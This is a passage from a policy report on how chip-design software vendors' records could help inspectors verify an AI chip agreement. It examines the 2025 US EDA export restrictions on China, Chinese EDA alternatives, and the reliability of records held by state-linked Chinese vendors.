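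The fear of sanctions is reasonable, because BIS collects export records and also helps decide which companies go on the Entity List. A treaty could forbid officials to use registry information for sanctions, but officials who had read a Chinese chip designer's customer list would still know what was in it. It would be safer for suppliers to send records directly to an international body, without a copy to BIS.

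That would not remove the fear of espionage. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Companies have a similar fear about competitors, since a list of unfinished accelerators, with their processes and expected dates, would be valuable to Nvidia as well as to a government.

Joint audits could reduce the suspicion, though they would be better at detecting systematic bias than at finding one carefully hidden project. Chinese and American auditors could visit Synopsys together, choose a random sample of payments and trace each one back to a customer contract. If each of 1,000 contracts had one payment and someone had removed 20 of the contracts, checking 100 payments would give about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one omission. If someone had removed only the contract for a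 single secret chip, the chance would be 10 percent.

Suppliers could also give every party a hash of their customer files each quarter. If a supplier later added or deleted a record, its files would no longer match the hash. This would make it harder for the United States to invent an old sale to a Chinese company during a dispute. The hash would not expose a record that was false when the supplier created it.

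Inspectors should also consider whose interests a record serves. If Cadence's files showed an undeclared chip by an American designer, China would have little reason to suspect that the United States had planted the evidence. A Cadence file that incriminated a Chinese designer would need support from a source outside American control, such as a Chinese design-service firm's invoice or the chip itself.

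## The 2025 US restrictions on EDA sales to China

The US government can order Synopsys and Cadence to open their files on Chinese customers. It can also stop them from selling to those customers, but then the companies create fewer records. In May 2025 the government restricted their software sales to all of China, and it lifted the restrictions in July, less than six weeks later. That was long enough to see which records depend on continuing sales.

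### Controls before 2025

Earlier US controls on EDA sales to China targeted specific customers, through the Entity List, or specific technologies. In August 2022 BIS began controlling software specially designed for chips with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel on every side. Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025) notes that Samsung introduced these transistors at three nanometers and that TSMC planned to do so at two. Most AI chips used older processes, so this control did not cover the tools for designing them. BIS also controls design software for advanced packages that combine several chips, according to Synopsys's filing for the quarter ending in July 2025.

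In December 2024 BIS clarified that a license key that unlocks a program, or renews the right to use it, is subject to the same export controls as the program itself. A vendor therefore can't avoid a control by delivering software before it begins and sending new keys afterward.

### The letters of May 2025

On May 23, 2025, BIS informed Cadence by letter that it needed an export license for EDA software and technology in categories 3D991 and 3E991. According to Cadence's description, quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence Design says engaging with BIS for clarification on EDA export license*, the requirement applied if any party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese "military end user" anywhere. It covered exports to China, re-exports from other countries and transfers within a country. BIS said it imposed the requirement because of an unacceptable risk that the products would reach the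 Chinese military.

Both categories are broad. The first covers ordinary chip-design software, and the second covers related technology, which can include IP blocks. Vendors could previously export both to most Chinese companies without a license.

Tony Hemmelgarn, who headed Siemens's industrial software business, said in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025) that Siemens received its notice on the same day. Synopsys (2025) announced that it received its letter on May 29, just after publishing its quarterly results, and it suspended its financial forecasts that day.

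BIS used "is informed" letters, which let it impose a requirement on one company without publishing a rule. Its November 2021 letter to Cadence was typical in that it concerned a single customer, Central South CAD Center. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* calls the 2025 letters a new use of the tool because they treated China as a whole as the risk. The law firm also notes that the letters bound only the companies that received them. A smaller American vendor without a letter could have continued selling.

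The wording may also have allowed a vendor to supply a Chinese company's engineering office in Singapore, which was not "in China", if no other party was in China and the company had no military role. In that case, an inspector would have found the customer's new licenses under a different name and in a different country. The January 2025 foundry rule, by contrast, also considers where a designer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

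### What customers lost

A source at a Chinese design company told Caixin that by May 29 Chinese customers could not download Cadence's software or Siemens's Calibre, a tool for sign-off checks. Synopsys's software was still available that day. On May 30 Synopsys wrote to its staff in China that it was stopping sales, deliveries and new orders there. It also disabled Chinese customers' access to SolvNetPlus, its support portal. Taipei Times (2025), which carried a Reuters report on the letter, says these steps also affected employees of global companies in China.

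Synopsys soon relaxed its response. Tom's Hardware's *Vital chipmaking software access restored to China* relayed a Digitimes report that several Chinese chip companies said they could log in to the portal again after a call between Presidents Trump and Xi on June 5. In mid-June, Mo and Goh of Reuters cited a source who said Synopsys had resumed some sales of hardware and IP, which allowed it to serve some existing clients. The portal had reopened without some of the documents on EDA software. Synopsys still wasn't selling its main design tools, so it could not take on new customers, who would have needed those tools to use the hardware and IP.

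Export classifications probably explain why hardware sales resumed first. In the case over Central South CAD Center, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed Cadence's hardware, software and IP under 3B991, 3D991, 3E991 or a residual category for unlisted items. The letter to Cadence did not include 3B991, which covers equipment. If Synopsys's letter had the same terms and its emulators have the same classification, Synopsys never needed an export license for them.

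According to Kirkland & Ellis, customers could keep using software they had already installed, but vendors could not provide updates, patches or other services. It is less certain how long the software would have kept working. TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025) relays a Chinese report that Synopsys's contracts run for two to three and a half years, with a new license key each year. According to that report, customers could therefore use the tools at least until their contracts ended.

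That conclusion looks too optimistic. Under the December 2024 clarification, each new annual key would have needed an export license. If renewal dates are spread evenly over the year, about 9 percent of customers would have needed a new key during the 34 days that the restrictions applied to Synopsys. If the restrictions had lasted six months, about half of customers would have needed one, and after a year all of them would have.

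A team in the middle of layout could probably have kept working during the restrictions with the software version it had, unless a tool crashed or the foundry issued a PDK that required a newer version. A company about to start a design had a harder decision, because it would have been committing a two-year project to tools that might stop working.

### Why the restrictions ended

On July 2 BIS withdrew the restrictions with immediate effect. Synopsys (2025) announced it was working to restore access, and Cadence did the same, according to TipRanks' *Cadence restoring access for affected customers as BIS rescinds license notice*. In a second statement on July 3, Hemmelgarn said Siemens had already restored full access and resumed sales and support.

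The United States withdrew the letters because of a trade agreement with China. The two governments held talks in London in early June, and on June 27 China's commerce ministry published details of a framework under which the United States would cancel some restrictions, according to Caixin's *US Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025). Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* says China would in turn ease its limits on exports of critical minerals. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) also describes the withdrawal as a step in carrying out the deal. The letters had cited only military risk, and the deal did not make Chinese military use of EDA software less likely, so the withdrawal was probably a concession rather than a new assessment of the risk.

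China could also put pressure on Synopsys. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reports that China's antitrust regulator had delayed approval of Synopsys's $35 billion purchase of Ansys, an engineering-software company. Synopsys completed the purchase on July 17, 15 days after the restrictions ended. The timing doesn't prove a connection, but a vendor awaiting a decision from Beijing might well hesitate to volunteer its Chinese customers' records to a registry.

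The older controls stayed in place after the withdrawal. Companies on the Entity List still needed individual export licenses, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Chipmakers See Relief as US Lifts EDA Tool Curbs*.

### Which records stopped

The restrictions affected the vendors' records unevenly. This table combines what the companies reported with what follows from the way each record arises:

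| Record | During the restrictions | Effect on an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| New EDA contracts and license files | Stopped | A new design team would leave no record with the vendor |
| Annual license keys | Probably stopped, unless BIS issued an export license | The vendor could not tell whether an old customer was still designing |
| Downloads and support requests | Stopped, then partly resumed at Synopsys in June | Dated evidence of work near tape-out would disappear |
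| Hardware and IP deliveries | Stopped at Synopsys, then partly resumed | Evidence about some existing customers would return |
| Usage log on the customer's server | Continued | The customer would still have to hand it over |
| Call-home data from unlicensed copies | Probably continued, because the data travel from China to the vendor | The vendor could still detect some unlicensed use |
| Foundry and design-service files | Outside the letters | A tape-out could still appear there |

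The restrictions therefore reduced vendors' evidence most for new customers and barely affected the evidence held by customers themselves. In a long cutoff, call-home data might become more important if customers turned to unlicensed copies. Cadence's alleged count of unlicensed uses at Yunjing covers these weeks, but the total does not show how many uses occurred then.

A gap in the records could also mislead an inspector. Suppose a Chinese company sends Synopsys support requests every few days through May 29, 2025, and then stops. In an ordinary month, this might mean that the company had finished sign-off and taped out its chip, but here it could have just lost access to the support portal. An inspector would need to compare each vendor's records with the dates of any export restrictions before drawing conclusions from a sudden stop.

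Companies still had to keep their records after BIS withdrew the restrictions. When BIS lifted similar restrictions on Enterprise Products Partners, a pipeline company, it reminded the company in a letter quoted by Export Compliance Daily to keep its shipment records, including those from the restricted period. The same record-keeping rules apply to EDA vendors, but a vendor that halted its sales has few shipments to record.

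### An export license for each sale, or no sale

Formally, the letters required vendors to get permission for sales but did not ban them. If BIS had approved most applications, inspectors might have had better evidence than before. The vendor has to submit an application before delivery, and it normally includes the buyer, the product, its value and the intended use. Within a year or so, BIS would have had a list of nearly every company in China that licensed tools from the three vendors, and the vendors would have kept their own records.

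The government's copy would have some of the same faults as the original. An application for a layout tool would contain little about any one chip. If Cadence had applied for permission to supply Central South CAD Center, the application would have listed the customer under that alias. BIS also cannot freely share applications with an international inspector.

Synopsys halted sales in response to its letter, and BIS had little time to process license applications before it withdrew the restrictions. The episode therefore resembled a cutoff much more than a working licensing system.

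If the cutoff lasted, customers' main options would be to keep using their installed tools until the license keys expired, find unlicensed copies, or switch to Chinese suppliers. Switching would reduce inspectors' chances of corroborating a tape-out the most, because a company that changes its tools may also change its IP vendor.

The size of the loss depends on how many violators switch. In the earlier illustration, inspectors who could check all three kinds of supplier missed 12 percent of undeclared tape-outs. Suppose a third of violators now switch to Chinese tools and IP blocks whose suppliers' files are closed to inspectors. For these violators only the design-service records remain, with their 40 percent chance of detection, so inspectors miss 60 percent of their tape-outs. The overall share that inspectors miss rises to 28 percent:

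1/3 × 60% + 2/3 × 12% = 28%

Lifting the cutoff might not reverse this. Engineers who have spent a year learning new tools and have converted their design files have less reason to switch back. Even a company that never lost access might want a second supplier after seeing BIS cut off the whole country by letter.

### Revenue from China

Synopsys's revenue from China fell by 18 percent in its 2025 fiscal year, which ended on October 31, according to Synopsys' *Segment Disclosure*. The percentages in the last column follow from its figures:

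| Fiscal year | Revenue from China | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $855.0 million | 16.1% |
| 2024 | $989.5 million | 16.1% |
| 2025 | $814.3 million | 11.5% |

The letters can explain only part of this fall. Visible Alpha's *Synopsys to see China revenue drop 16% YOY amid US export curbs* mentions a 29 percent year-on-year decline in one quarter, apparently the one that ended in April 2025, before the letters. Synopsys blamed a weak Chinese economy as well as export controls. China's share of total revenue also fell because revenue grew elsewhere, partly through the purchase of Ansys.

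Revenue is also a slow indicator. Synopsys generally spreads the revenue from a software license over about three years, so a customer that stops buying today still contributes to next year's figures. Synopsys told investors that its Chinese business improved from the previous quarter in May to July 2025, even though the restrictions applied for 34 days of that period.

China's share of Cadence's revenue fell from 11 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 9 percent in the second, according to Cadence's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Nine percent of that quarter's $1.275 billion in revenue is about $115 million. The company's finance chief still expected revenue from China to rise slightly over the full year, which suggests he did not expect many customers to leave.

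IP sales should react faster. Cadence says in its *CDNS FY 2025 Form 10-K* that its hardware and IP sales depend on customers starting new design projects, and that it records much of this revenue on delivery. Synopsys lost some IP deals it had expected, partly because the restrictions disrupted new designs in China, according to Reuters. Its IP revenue fell by 8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. But Synopsys also blamed trouble at a major foundry customer and its own product decisions, and it didn't say how much revenue each factor had cost.

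These results are only weak evidence that some customers switched to Chinese suppliers. A customer that didn't sign an IP contract in June 2025 might have postponed its chip, canceled it, designed the block itself or bought one from another vendor. Synopsys (2026) reported in August 2026 that its IP business had returned to year-on-year growth. That result is worldwide, so it doesn't show whether Chinese customers came back.

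A registry would make switching easier to measure. If a Chinese company let its Synopsys licenses lapse in 2025 but declared three tape-outs in 2027, it must have used other tools, an unlicensed copy or a design-service firm. Synopsys could probably identify the lapsed customers by region, since it assigns revenue by the location of its license "seats". But it relies on internal allocations for contracts that cover several regions, so an inspector could not treat the location as exact.

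### Later threats and rules

In October 2025, after China announced tighter controls on rare-earth exports, President Trump said the United States would restrict exports of "any and all critical software" from November 1. He didn't define the term, but it could easily have included EDA. The two governments reached a truce on October 30, and the restrictions did not take effect.

As part of the truce, BIS also suspended, for a year from November 10, 2025, a rule it had introduced in September. The rule extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on the list. While such a rule is in force, an EDA vendor has to find out who owns a Chinese customer before selling to it. That information would help an inspector connect a subsidiary's tool licenses with a tape-out declared by its parent.

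## Chinese EDA tools and other ways to design without Western suppliers

A Chinese chip designer that stops buying from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens can buy from Chinese EDA vendors, keep using old copies of Western tools, write its own tools or download free ones. Any of these would reduce the records that inspectors could find in the West. How much a registry would lose depends on whether the designer replaces every Western tool or only some, and on who can read the new suppliers' files.

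### Chinese vendors' sales and market share

The largest Chinese vendor is Empyrean Technology, based in Beijing. Its revenue rose 8 percent in 2025 to 1.325 billion yuan, or about $185 million, according to its annual report summary, *2025 年年度报告摘要* (2026). That is less than a quarter of what Synopsys earned in China in its 2025 fiscal year. Growth sped up in 2026. *华大九天(301269)：26Q3业绩明显加速 数字全流程与AI产品布局日益完善* (Pu and Chen, 2026), a broker's note, gives revenue of 960 million yuan for the first nine months of the year, 19 percent more than a year earlier.

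Two other vendors, Primarius and Semitronix, are listed on mainland China's stock exchanges. Primarius is best known for circuit simulation and transistor models, and Semitronix helps fabs increase the share of chips that work. In the first half of 2026, Semitronix's revenue rose 39 percent to 341 million yuan and Primarius's rose 10 percent, according to Securities Times' *EDA龙头业绩出炉* (2026). Semitronix also sells test equipment, and neither company specializes in laying out large digital chips, so their growth is poor evidence that anyone can design an accelerator without Western tools.

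Estimates of market share differ, but all of them leave Chinese vendors with a minority of their home market. Reinsch and Junusova (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, cite figures that put the three Western vendors' share at about 90 percent in 2021 and 80 percent in 2023. MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025) puts it at more than 70 percent. Empyrean's chairman, Liu Weiping, told Yang (2026, *华大九天董事长刘伟平：后摩尔时代工具革命 EDA开辟芯片设计新路径*) that Chinese vendors had 20 percent of the market and that he expected their share to reach at least half within three to five years.

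Liu's 20 percent may be a little high. *国产 EDA 并购潮涌，AI+先进制程驱动“芯片之母”崛起* (Wu and Hu, 2025) forecasts that the Chinese market will grow by 20 percent to 22.2 billion yuan in 2026, which implies about 18.5 billion in 2025. Empyrean's revenue would then be about 7 percent of the market, and the other Chinese vendors would together have to sell nearly twice as much as Empyrean for the Chinese share to reach 20 percent.

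Even an exact market share for Chinese EDA tools wouldn't let an inspector work out how many designs leave no record in the West. A 20 percent share could mean that every Chinese designer spends a fifth of its budget on Chinese tools and still has contracts with Western vendors. It could also mean that a fifth of designers buy only Chinese tools, and so are missing from Western files, while the rest buy none.

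### How far the tools can replace Western ones

Liu told Yang that designing, packaging and testing a chip takes about 60 core tools, and that Empyrean has mature versions of 80 percent of them. That would leave it about 12 short, and it plans to develop or buy the rest. The percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because a designer with an excellent simulator but no layout tool, for example, can't finish a chip.

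Newer Chinese firms cover some of the gaps. X-Epic and UniVista sell simulation and emulation products. Giga Design Automation offers tools for synthesis, placement and routing, and timing. Phlexing Technology focuses on sign-off. AMEDAC, a joint venture that Synopsys helped form in 2019, works on manufacturing software.

The best public evidence of a tool's quality is certification by a foundry, which normally means that the tool gave accurate enough results on the foundry's test cases. Certification doesn't mean that anyone has taped out a chip with the tool. Empyrean lists certifications at 4 nm for circuit simulation, 14 nm for one kind of power analysis and 28 nm for layout checks.

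| Step | Chinese tools | Evidence | Difficulty of replacing Western tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit simulation | Empyrean's ALPS, Primarius | Foundry certification of ALPS at 4 nm | Low |
| Simulation of the chip's code | Empyrean, X-Epic, UniVista | Products on sale; little dependence on the process | Moderate |
| Emulation | X-Epic, UniVista | Products on sale; little dependence on the process | Moderate |
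| Logic synthesis | Giga Design Automation | No certification on Empyrean's list | High |
| Placement and routing | Giga Design Automation, X-Times | No certification on Empyrean's list | Highest |
| Timing checks | Empyrean's Hima Time, Giga Design Automation | Empyrean released Hima Time in 2025 and lists no certification for it | High |
| Power checks | Empyrean, Phlexing | Foundry certification of Empyrean's Patron at 14 nm | Moderate |
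| Layout checks | Empyrean's Argus | Foundry certification at 28 nm | High on advanced processes |
| Mask correction and preparation | AMEDAC, Empyrean | Mainly company claims | High, but mostly the foundry's problem |

The difficulty ratings are rough judgments. Empyrean doesn't name the foundries that certified its tools, but ALPS also has a certification at eight nanometers. Samsung has a process of that name and TSMC doesn't, so Samsung probably issued it. If so, the certification is little evidence that the tool works with the processes of SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's most advanced chips. SMIC could also have approved Chinese tools privately, since neither SMIC nor the toolmaker gains much by letting US export officials know about its progress, so the published list is a minimum.

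Placement and routing tools are probably the hardest to replace. They have to position tens of millions of gates, connect them and correct any signals that arrive late, and each correction can create new problems nearby. Empyrean evidently had a gap here. *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, November 2026) described Empyrean's latest deals as aimed at verification, placement and routing, and logic optimization. Pu and Chen write that Empyrean invested in companies including X-Times, for placement and routing, and Easy-Logic, for making late changes to a design.

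A weak layout tool usually produces a larger, slower or hotter chip rather than one that doesn't work. A secret government project might accept such a chip even if a company competing with Nvidia would not. Accelerators are also easier to lay out than some other chips in one respect, because engineers can lay out one arithmetic unit carefully and then copy it thousands of times.

Mistakes in sign-off are more dangerous because if a checking tool misses a short circuit or a late signal, the masks and the first wafers may be worthless. A cautious designer would therefore probably keep a Western checking tool longer than its other Western tools, at least until its foundry had approved a replacement.

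The foundry does mask correction, so a designer can't remove this obstacle by changing its own tools. SMIC makes seven-nanometer chips by printing a single layer with several masks, a method called multi-patterning. Reinsch and Junusova note that the US controls of December 2024 targeted the software for this method. Empyrean says it can now produce terabytes of mask data in under eight hours, but that doesn't show that its corrections are accurate.

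Switching to Chinese emulators may shift a designer's dependence on Western suppliers from software to hardware. Chinese emulators have generally relied on large reprogrammable chips, and American companies make the biggest of these. A designer that bought an emulator from UniVista instead of Cadence would disappear from Cadence's delivery records, but UniVista would still need a supplier for the chips.

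### Huawei's tool chain and the evidence for finished chips

Huawei has more reason than most companies to replace Western tools, because US sanctions have cut it off from updates and technical support. It claims that its own software can design chips at 14 nanometers and above, according to Reinsch and Junusova. TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Huawei linked tools from Chinese vendors into a working chain and tested it on an actual chip project.

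Xataka's *Huawei acelera su plan para diseñar chips sin depender de Occidente* adds that Huawei and Phlexing developed tools for checking a chip before it goes to the fab. Huawei combined these with tools from Empyrean and others, and "supposedly" already has a large batch of chips ready for production. If so, some designers may soon be able to complete a chip design without Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens. But the claim comes from Huawei, and a chip ready for production may still fail when the foundry makes it.

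Even after a chip goes on sale, it is hard for outsiders to confirm that its designer used only Chinese tools, because they would need the design files or the usage logs. TechInsights can take a processor apart to identify the foundry and estimate the process, but the circuit doesn't show which software was used to design it. Huawei's seven-nanometer chips are therefore weak evidence of what Chinese EDA can do, although they are good evidence of what SMIC can make.

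Empyrean's count has a similar weakness. Liu told Yang that the company has more than 700 customers and helped them develop over 4,000 kinds of chips in 2025. That is about six per customer. Empyrean is strongest in analog, memory and display chips, and it could presumably claim to have helped a customer that used one of its simulators. The total doesn't show how many accelerators, if any, companies have designed with Chinese tools.

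Huawei's latest design method may give Chinese tools an advantage. In 2026 the company proposed what it calls the Tau scaling law, with which it aims to make chips faster by cutting signal travel time rather than shrinking transistors. One technique, LogicFolding, stacks a circuit in layers so that long horizontal wires become short vertical ones. Every step from planning to sign-off then has to cover several layers at once. Liu says Empyrean's three-dimensional design tools have already supported successful tape-outs.

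If designers adopt LogicFolding, they may choose Empyrean's tools because they suit the method, not only because of sanctions. Western records would then be less complete even if the United States never restricted EDA again. It is too early to assume this will happen. *Can Huawei's breakthrough help China's chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (Cao, 2026) reported analysts' warnings that breaking US dominance would be far from easy. According to Xataka, commercial products have not yet shown the performance Huawei promises.

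### Why one Western tool matters

A Chinese accelerator company might simulate its circuits with Empyrean's software and lay them out with a tool from X-Times, but still check the layout with Siemens's Calibre. Siemens would have a contract with the company, a record of each license renewal and perhaps a support request from the week before tape-out. An inspector could learn from Siemens alone that the company was able to finish chips. If the company then replaced Calibre too, Siemens would have no records of its later work.

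Replacing nine tools out of ten therefore cuts an inspector's chance of noticing the company by less than 90 percent. If each of ten tools had an independent 80 percent chance of being Chinese, only about 11 percent of companies would use Chinese tools for all ten. In practice the choices aren't independent, because a company under sanctions has the same reason to replace every tool, and a government can order a secret project to do so.

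Chinese vendors are strongest in circuit simulation, which engineers may do long before tape-out or for a design they never finish. They are weaker in placement and routing and in layout checks, whose records come closest to tape-out. As long as this remains true, inspectors will lose the less useful records first when a company switches gradually from Western to Chinese tools.

A company that avoids American vendors may also leave records in other foreign countries. Reinsch and Junusova cite a 2023 count of 63 firms whose EDA software China used, including 37 Chinese firms, 14 American ones, and others from Germany, India, France, Britain, Romania and Japan. Most of the smaller firms sell tools for only one or two design steps, so their files would rarely identify a particular chip. But both Washington and Beijing might find a German or Indian vendor's records easier to trust.

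### Old licenses and unlicensed copies

Huawei's chip-design arm, HiSilicon, bought many ten-year EDA licenses, according to Reinsch and Junusova. The licenses support designs down to seven nanometers. If HiSilicon bought them shortly before the 2019 sanctions, they would expire around 2029. The original contracts should still show that HiSilicon had the tools, but they can't show which of its later chips it designed with them.

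The ten-year licenses are unusually long. Richardson and Aarne, in *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls*, cite estimates that typical contracts last one to three years. They also repeat a rumor that Huawei signed a multi-year deal just before the US controls of October 2022. The rumor is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the ten-year licenses.

Old software becomes harder to use as the foundry's process changes. Richardson and Aarne estimate from Chinese writers' accounts that foundries update their PDKs about once a month, and say that a foundry generally supports only the latest version. According to the Chinese writers, the update also checks the customer's software license, so a foundry that wanted to could easily identify anyone using a pirated copy. A foundry that was helping the designer could skip the check.

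Richardson and Aarne put the practical limit for people using pirated design software without a company's backing at 28 nanometers. They say Huawei might do better, but think piracy was the least likely explanation for its seven-nanometer chips, because a company that sells abroad could be sued there. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a military laboratory with no foreign sales. Call-home data might still expose an unlicensed copy, but not on an offline computer.

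Richardson and Aarne think sanctioned Chinese designers are most likely to get American tools through shell companies and other intermediaries. In that case the Western vendor has a record, but under the wrong name, as Cadence did with Central South CAD Center. An inspector would be more likely to correct a false name than to find a customer who never contacted the vendor.

### Free tools and Chinese IP blocks

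Open-source tools leave even less evidence than pirated ones, because anyone can download them legally without signing a contract. OpenROAD, a project led by the University of California San Diego, turns a chip's code into a finished layout. Its developers report hundreds of tape-outs, mostly on old 130- and 180-nanometer processes, and have adapted it to a 12-nanometer process. The Chinese project iEDA has reported tape-outs at 110 and 28 nanometers, with up to about 1.5 million gates.

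An accelerator is much larger than these designs. At four transistors per gate, 1.5 million gates come to 6 million transistors, while Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. A team that laid out an accelerator with free tools would also need the foundry's PDK, and might need a commercial tool for the final checks. Open-source tools are more likely to fill a gap in a Chinese tool chain than to replace all of it.

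RISC-V has gone much further. HiSilicon has been working to replace Arm's designs with RISC-V ones, according to Reinsch and Junusova. Nvidia uses its own RISC-V control cores inside its accelerators, including those made on TSMC's four-nanometer-class processes. A designer that does the same doesn't appear in Arm's files, but a registry loses little by this omission because an Arm core is a poor sign of an AI chip.

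Chinese interface blocks would remove more evidence from Western suppliers' records, because an order for an HBM interface is one of the best early signs of an accelerator. The Chinese vendor Innosilicon advertises HBM interfaces. In 2020 it announced that it had taped out and tested a chip on SMIC's N+1 process, which is close to seven nanometers, using only Chinese IP blocks. This is the company's own claim, and it doesn't prove that an Innosilicon HBM interface worked on that process. Huawei designs many of its own blocks, so it may not need a vendor.

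VeriSilicon is another possible source of records. According to Reinsch and Junusova, it held about 3 percent of the world market for IP blocks, and 60 customers had adopted its processor designs for AI. Many of these blocks probably went into cameras, phones and other small devices. An inspector would need to know how many copies of a block a chip contained before treating an order as evidence of a data-center accelerator.

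| Alternative | Most advanced process | Quality of the evidence | Record in the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSilicon's ten-year licenses | 7 nm | Stated capability of the tools; unclear which chips used them | The original contract |
| Unlicensed copies without corporate backing | 28 nm | An estimate by Richardson and Aarne | Call-home data, if the computer is online |
| Huawei's own tools | 14 nm | Huawei's claim | None |
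| OpenROAD | 12 nm | Developers' reports | Perhaps an anonymous download |
| iEDA | 28 nm | Developers' reports of tape-outs | None |
| RISC-V cores | 4 nm class | Nvidia products on sale | None, unless the designer licenses the core from a Western vendor |
| Chinese IP blocks | Close to 7 nm | Innosilicon's announcement | None |

### AI agents as chip designers

EDA vendors now sell AI agents that run their tools. So far these help with parts of a design, and Empyrean's best measured result on a digital chip is modest. In a test on an open-source processor, its agent created more than 200 standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that layout tools arrange. Of these, 118 improved the design, and the maximum frequency rose about 1 percent, from 1.81 to 1.83 gigahertz, according to United Daily News's *讓晶片設計24小時不間斷 陸國產EDA巨頭華大九天殺進Agent賽道* (2026). The company reported this gain, which was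 not measured on a finished chip.

Liu told Yang that agents would use EDA tools, not replace them, and that sign-off would keep its present form and still require human judgment. Liu sells EDA tools, so he has a reason to say this, but an agent that creates a layout still needs reliable software to check it.

Charging for agents by use could produce better records. Liu expects that vendors may sell agent services by the token, the unit of text that an AI model processes, as well as selling licenses. Unless a customer ran the agent on its own computers, the vendor would then have its own record of that customer's use, as it does when it rents out cloud tools by the hour.

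### The records that Chinese vendors hold

Chinese vendors also have to send invoices, deliver software and answer customers' questions, so they should have most of the records that Western vendors no longer do. Empyrean may know more about some chips than Cadence does, because it is active in more parts of the business. Besides EDA tools, it sells IP blocks, designs test chips and develops PDKs for Chinese foundries. It says its kits cover more than 70 percent of these foundries' processes, but that figure doesn't show whether the rest include the advanced ones.

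The figure of 4,000 chips, like the tape-out counts that Western vendors advertise, may come from a list of projects that an inspector could compare directly with the registry.

Other Chinese vendors' records may be less complete. Unauthorized copying is a problem for them too, and Reinsch and Junusova say smaller vendors struggle to control it. Only seven of the 82 Chinese EDA companies in their account employ more than 200 people. A vendor with 40 employees may have no archive of support requests, and its customer database may be lost if a larger company buys it.

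Huawei's internal tools are the biggest exception. Its engineers can use another department's software without an invoice, and Huawei can decide whether to keep a usage log. If it supplies the tools to other Chinese designers, it may have contracts with them. For Huawei's own chips, the only records of tool use might be held by Huawei, the company under inspection.

Chinese EDA vendors could also come to hold records of foreign chips. Li suggests that Empyrean could offer Korean chip designers cheaper tools. If they accept, Empyrean, which is based in Beijing, will hold evidence about their chips. China would then have some records to offer in return for access to Synopsys's and Cadence's files, which might make a reciprocal agreement easier to negotiate.

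### What an agreement would have to require of them

An agreement would have to require Chinese vendors to keep their contracts, customer lists, and records of deliveries and support requests for a fixed period, and to pass them on if another company bought the business. Chinese law would also have to authorize disclosure, since the Data Security Law could otherwise prevent it. The same duties should apply to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, because China would be unlikely to accept them if they applied only to Chinese vendors such as Empyrean.

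Duties that applied only to vendors would miss internal and open-source tools, so designers would need duties too. For each covered chip, a designer could declare which tool it used at each step and keep the usage logs for layout and sign-off. Foundries could give inspectors lists of who received their process design kits (PDKs), since even a secret designer that used only free software would need a PDK.

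Sign-off tools could also record a hash of every layout they check. Inspectors would look for each project's last hash in the registry. If it wasn't there, they could check the foundry's mask orders. This would be much better evidence than a usage log, but only if the registry stored the hash of the same file version the tool had checked.

A government determined to cheat could ask a vendor for a version of the tool that kept no records. Inspectors could compare the program on a designer's servers with an approved version, but only on servers they knew about. The measure would be most useful against a company acting without its government's help.

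### Whether a state-controlled vendor can be an independent witness

Empyrean is tied to the Chinese state through its ownership and funding. Two subsidiaries of the state-owned China Electronics Corporation together hold 33.9 percent of its shares, and China's national chip investment fund holds another 8.3 percent, according to Empyrean. Empyrean's *第二届董事会第二十二次会议决议公告* (2025), a board meeting notice, records a decision to accept state funds as a loan arranged through the company's controlling owner. Four of the 11 directors, including Liu, did not vote because of their connections to the other party to the loan.

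Government support also matters to Empyrean's profits. In the third quarter of 2026, the company earned a net profit of 72 million yuan and reported 67 million yuan of "other income", which Pu and Chen say consists mainly of tax refunds and subsidies for EDA projects. A company in this position would find it hard to refuse a government request to remove a customer from its files.

Through a subsidiary, China Electronics has also been the largest shareholder of Phytium, the chip designer in the Cadence case. If Phytium had designed an undeclared chip with Empyrean's tools, an inspector would have been asking one part of China Electronics for evidence against another.

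If Empyrean's files revealed an undeclared Chinese accelerator, they would be very convincing evidence, just as Cadence's files would be against an American designer. If the files showed no such chip, that would be weak evidence of compliance. A Western vendor's lack of records on a company that buys only Chinese tools would be no better, so an inspector would have little evidence either way.

Chinese vendors' files would still make cheating harder. Empyrean is a listed company with more than 50,000 shareholders, and an outside auditor checks its accounts. To hide a tool contract completely, the company would have to change its customer list, invoices, bank records and support messages so that they all still agreed. It could more easily record the sale under another customer's name. A financial auditor might accept this as long as the money had arrived, since the auditor's job isn't to find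 out which chip the customer was designing.

Records from several Chinese companies would be better than records from one, particularly if some were private firms with different owners. But the companies would all be under one government's authority, so an inspector couldn't treat their chances of revealing a chip as independent. If the government organized the project, it could give the EDA vendor, the IP vendor and the foundry the same instructions. If a company was hiding the chip from the government too, these records could be almost as useful as Western ones.

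IAEA inspectors already work with records that the inspected state controls. They compare the state's account of its nuclear material with the operators' records and take their own measurements. Chinese vendors' files could have a similar role in a chip agreement, as detailed declarations for inspectors to test. For independent corroboration, inspectors would need evidence that the Chinese government couldn't alter, such as a foreign supplier's delivery record or the chip itself.
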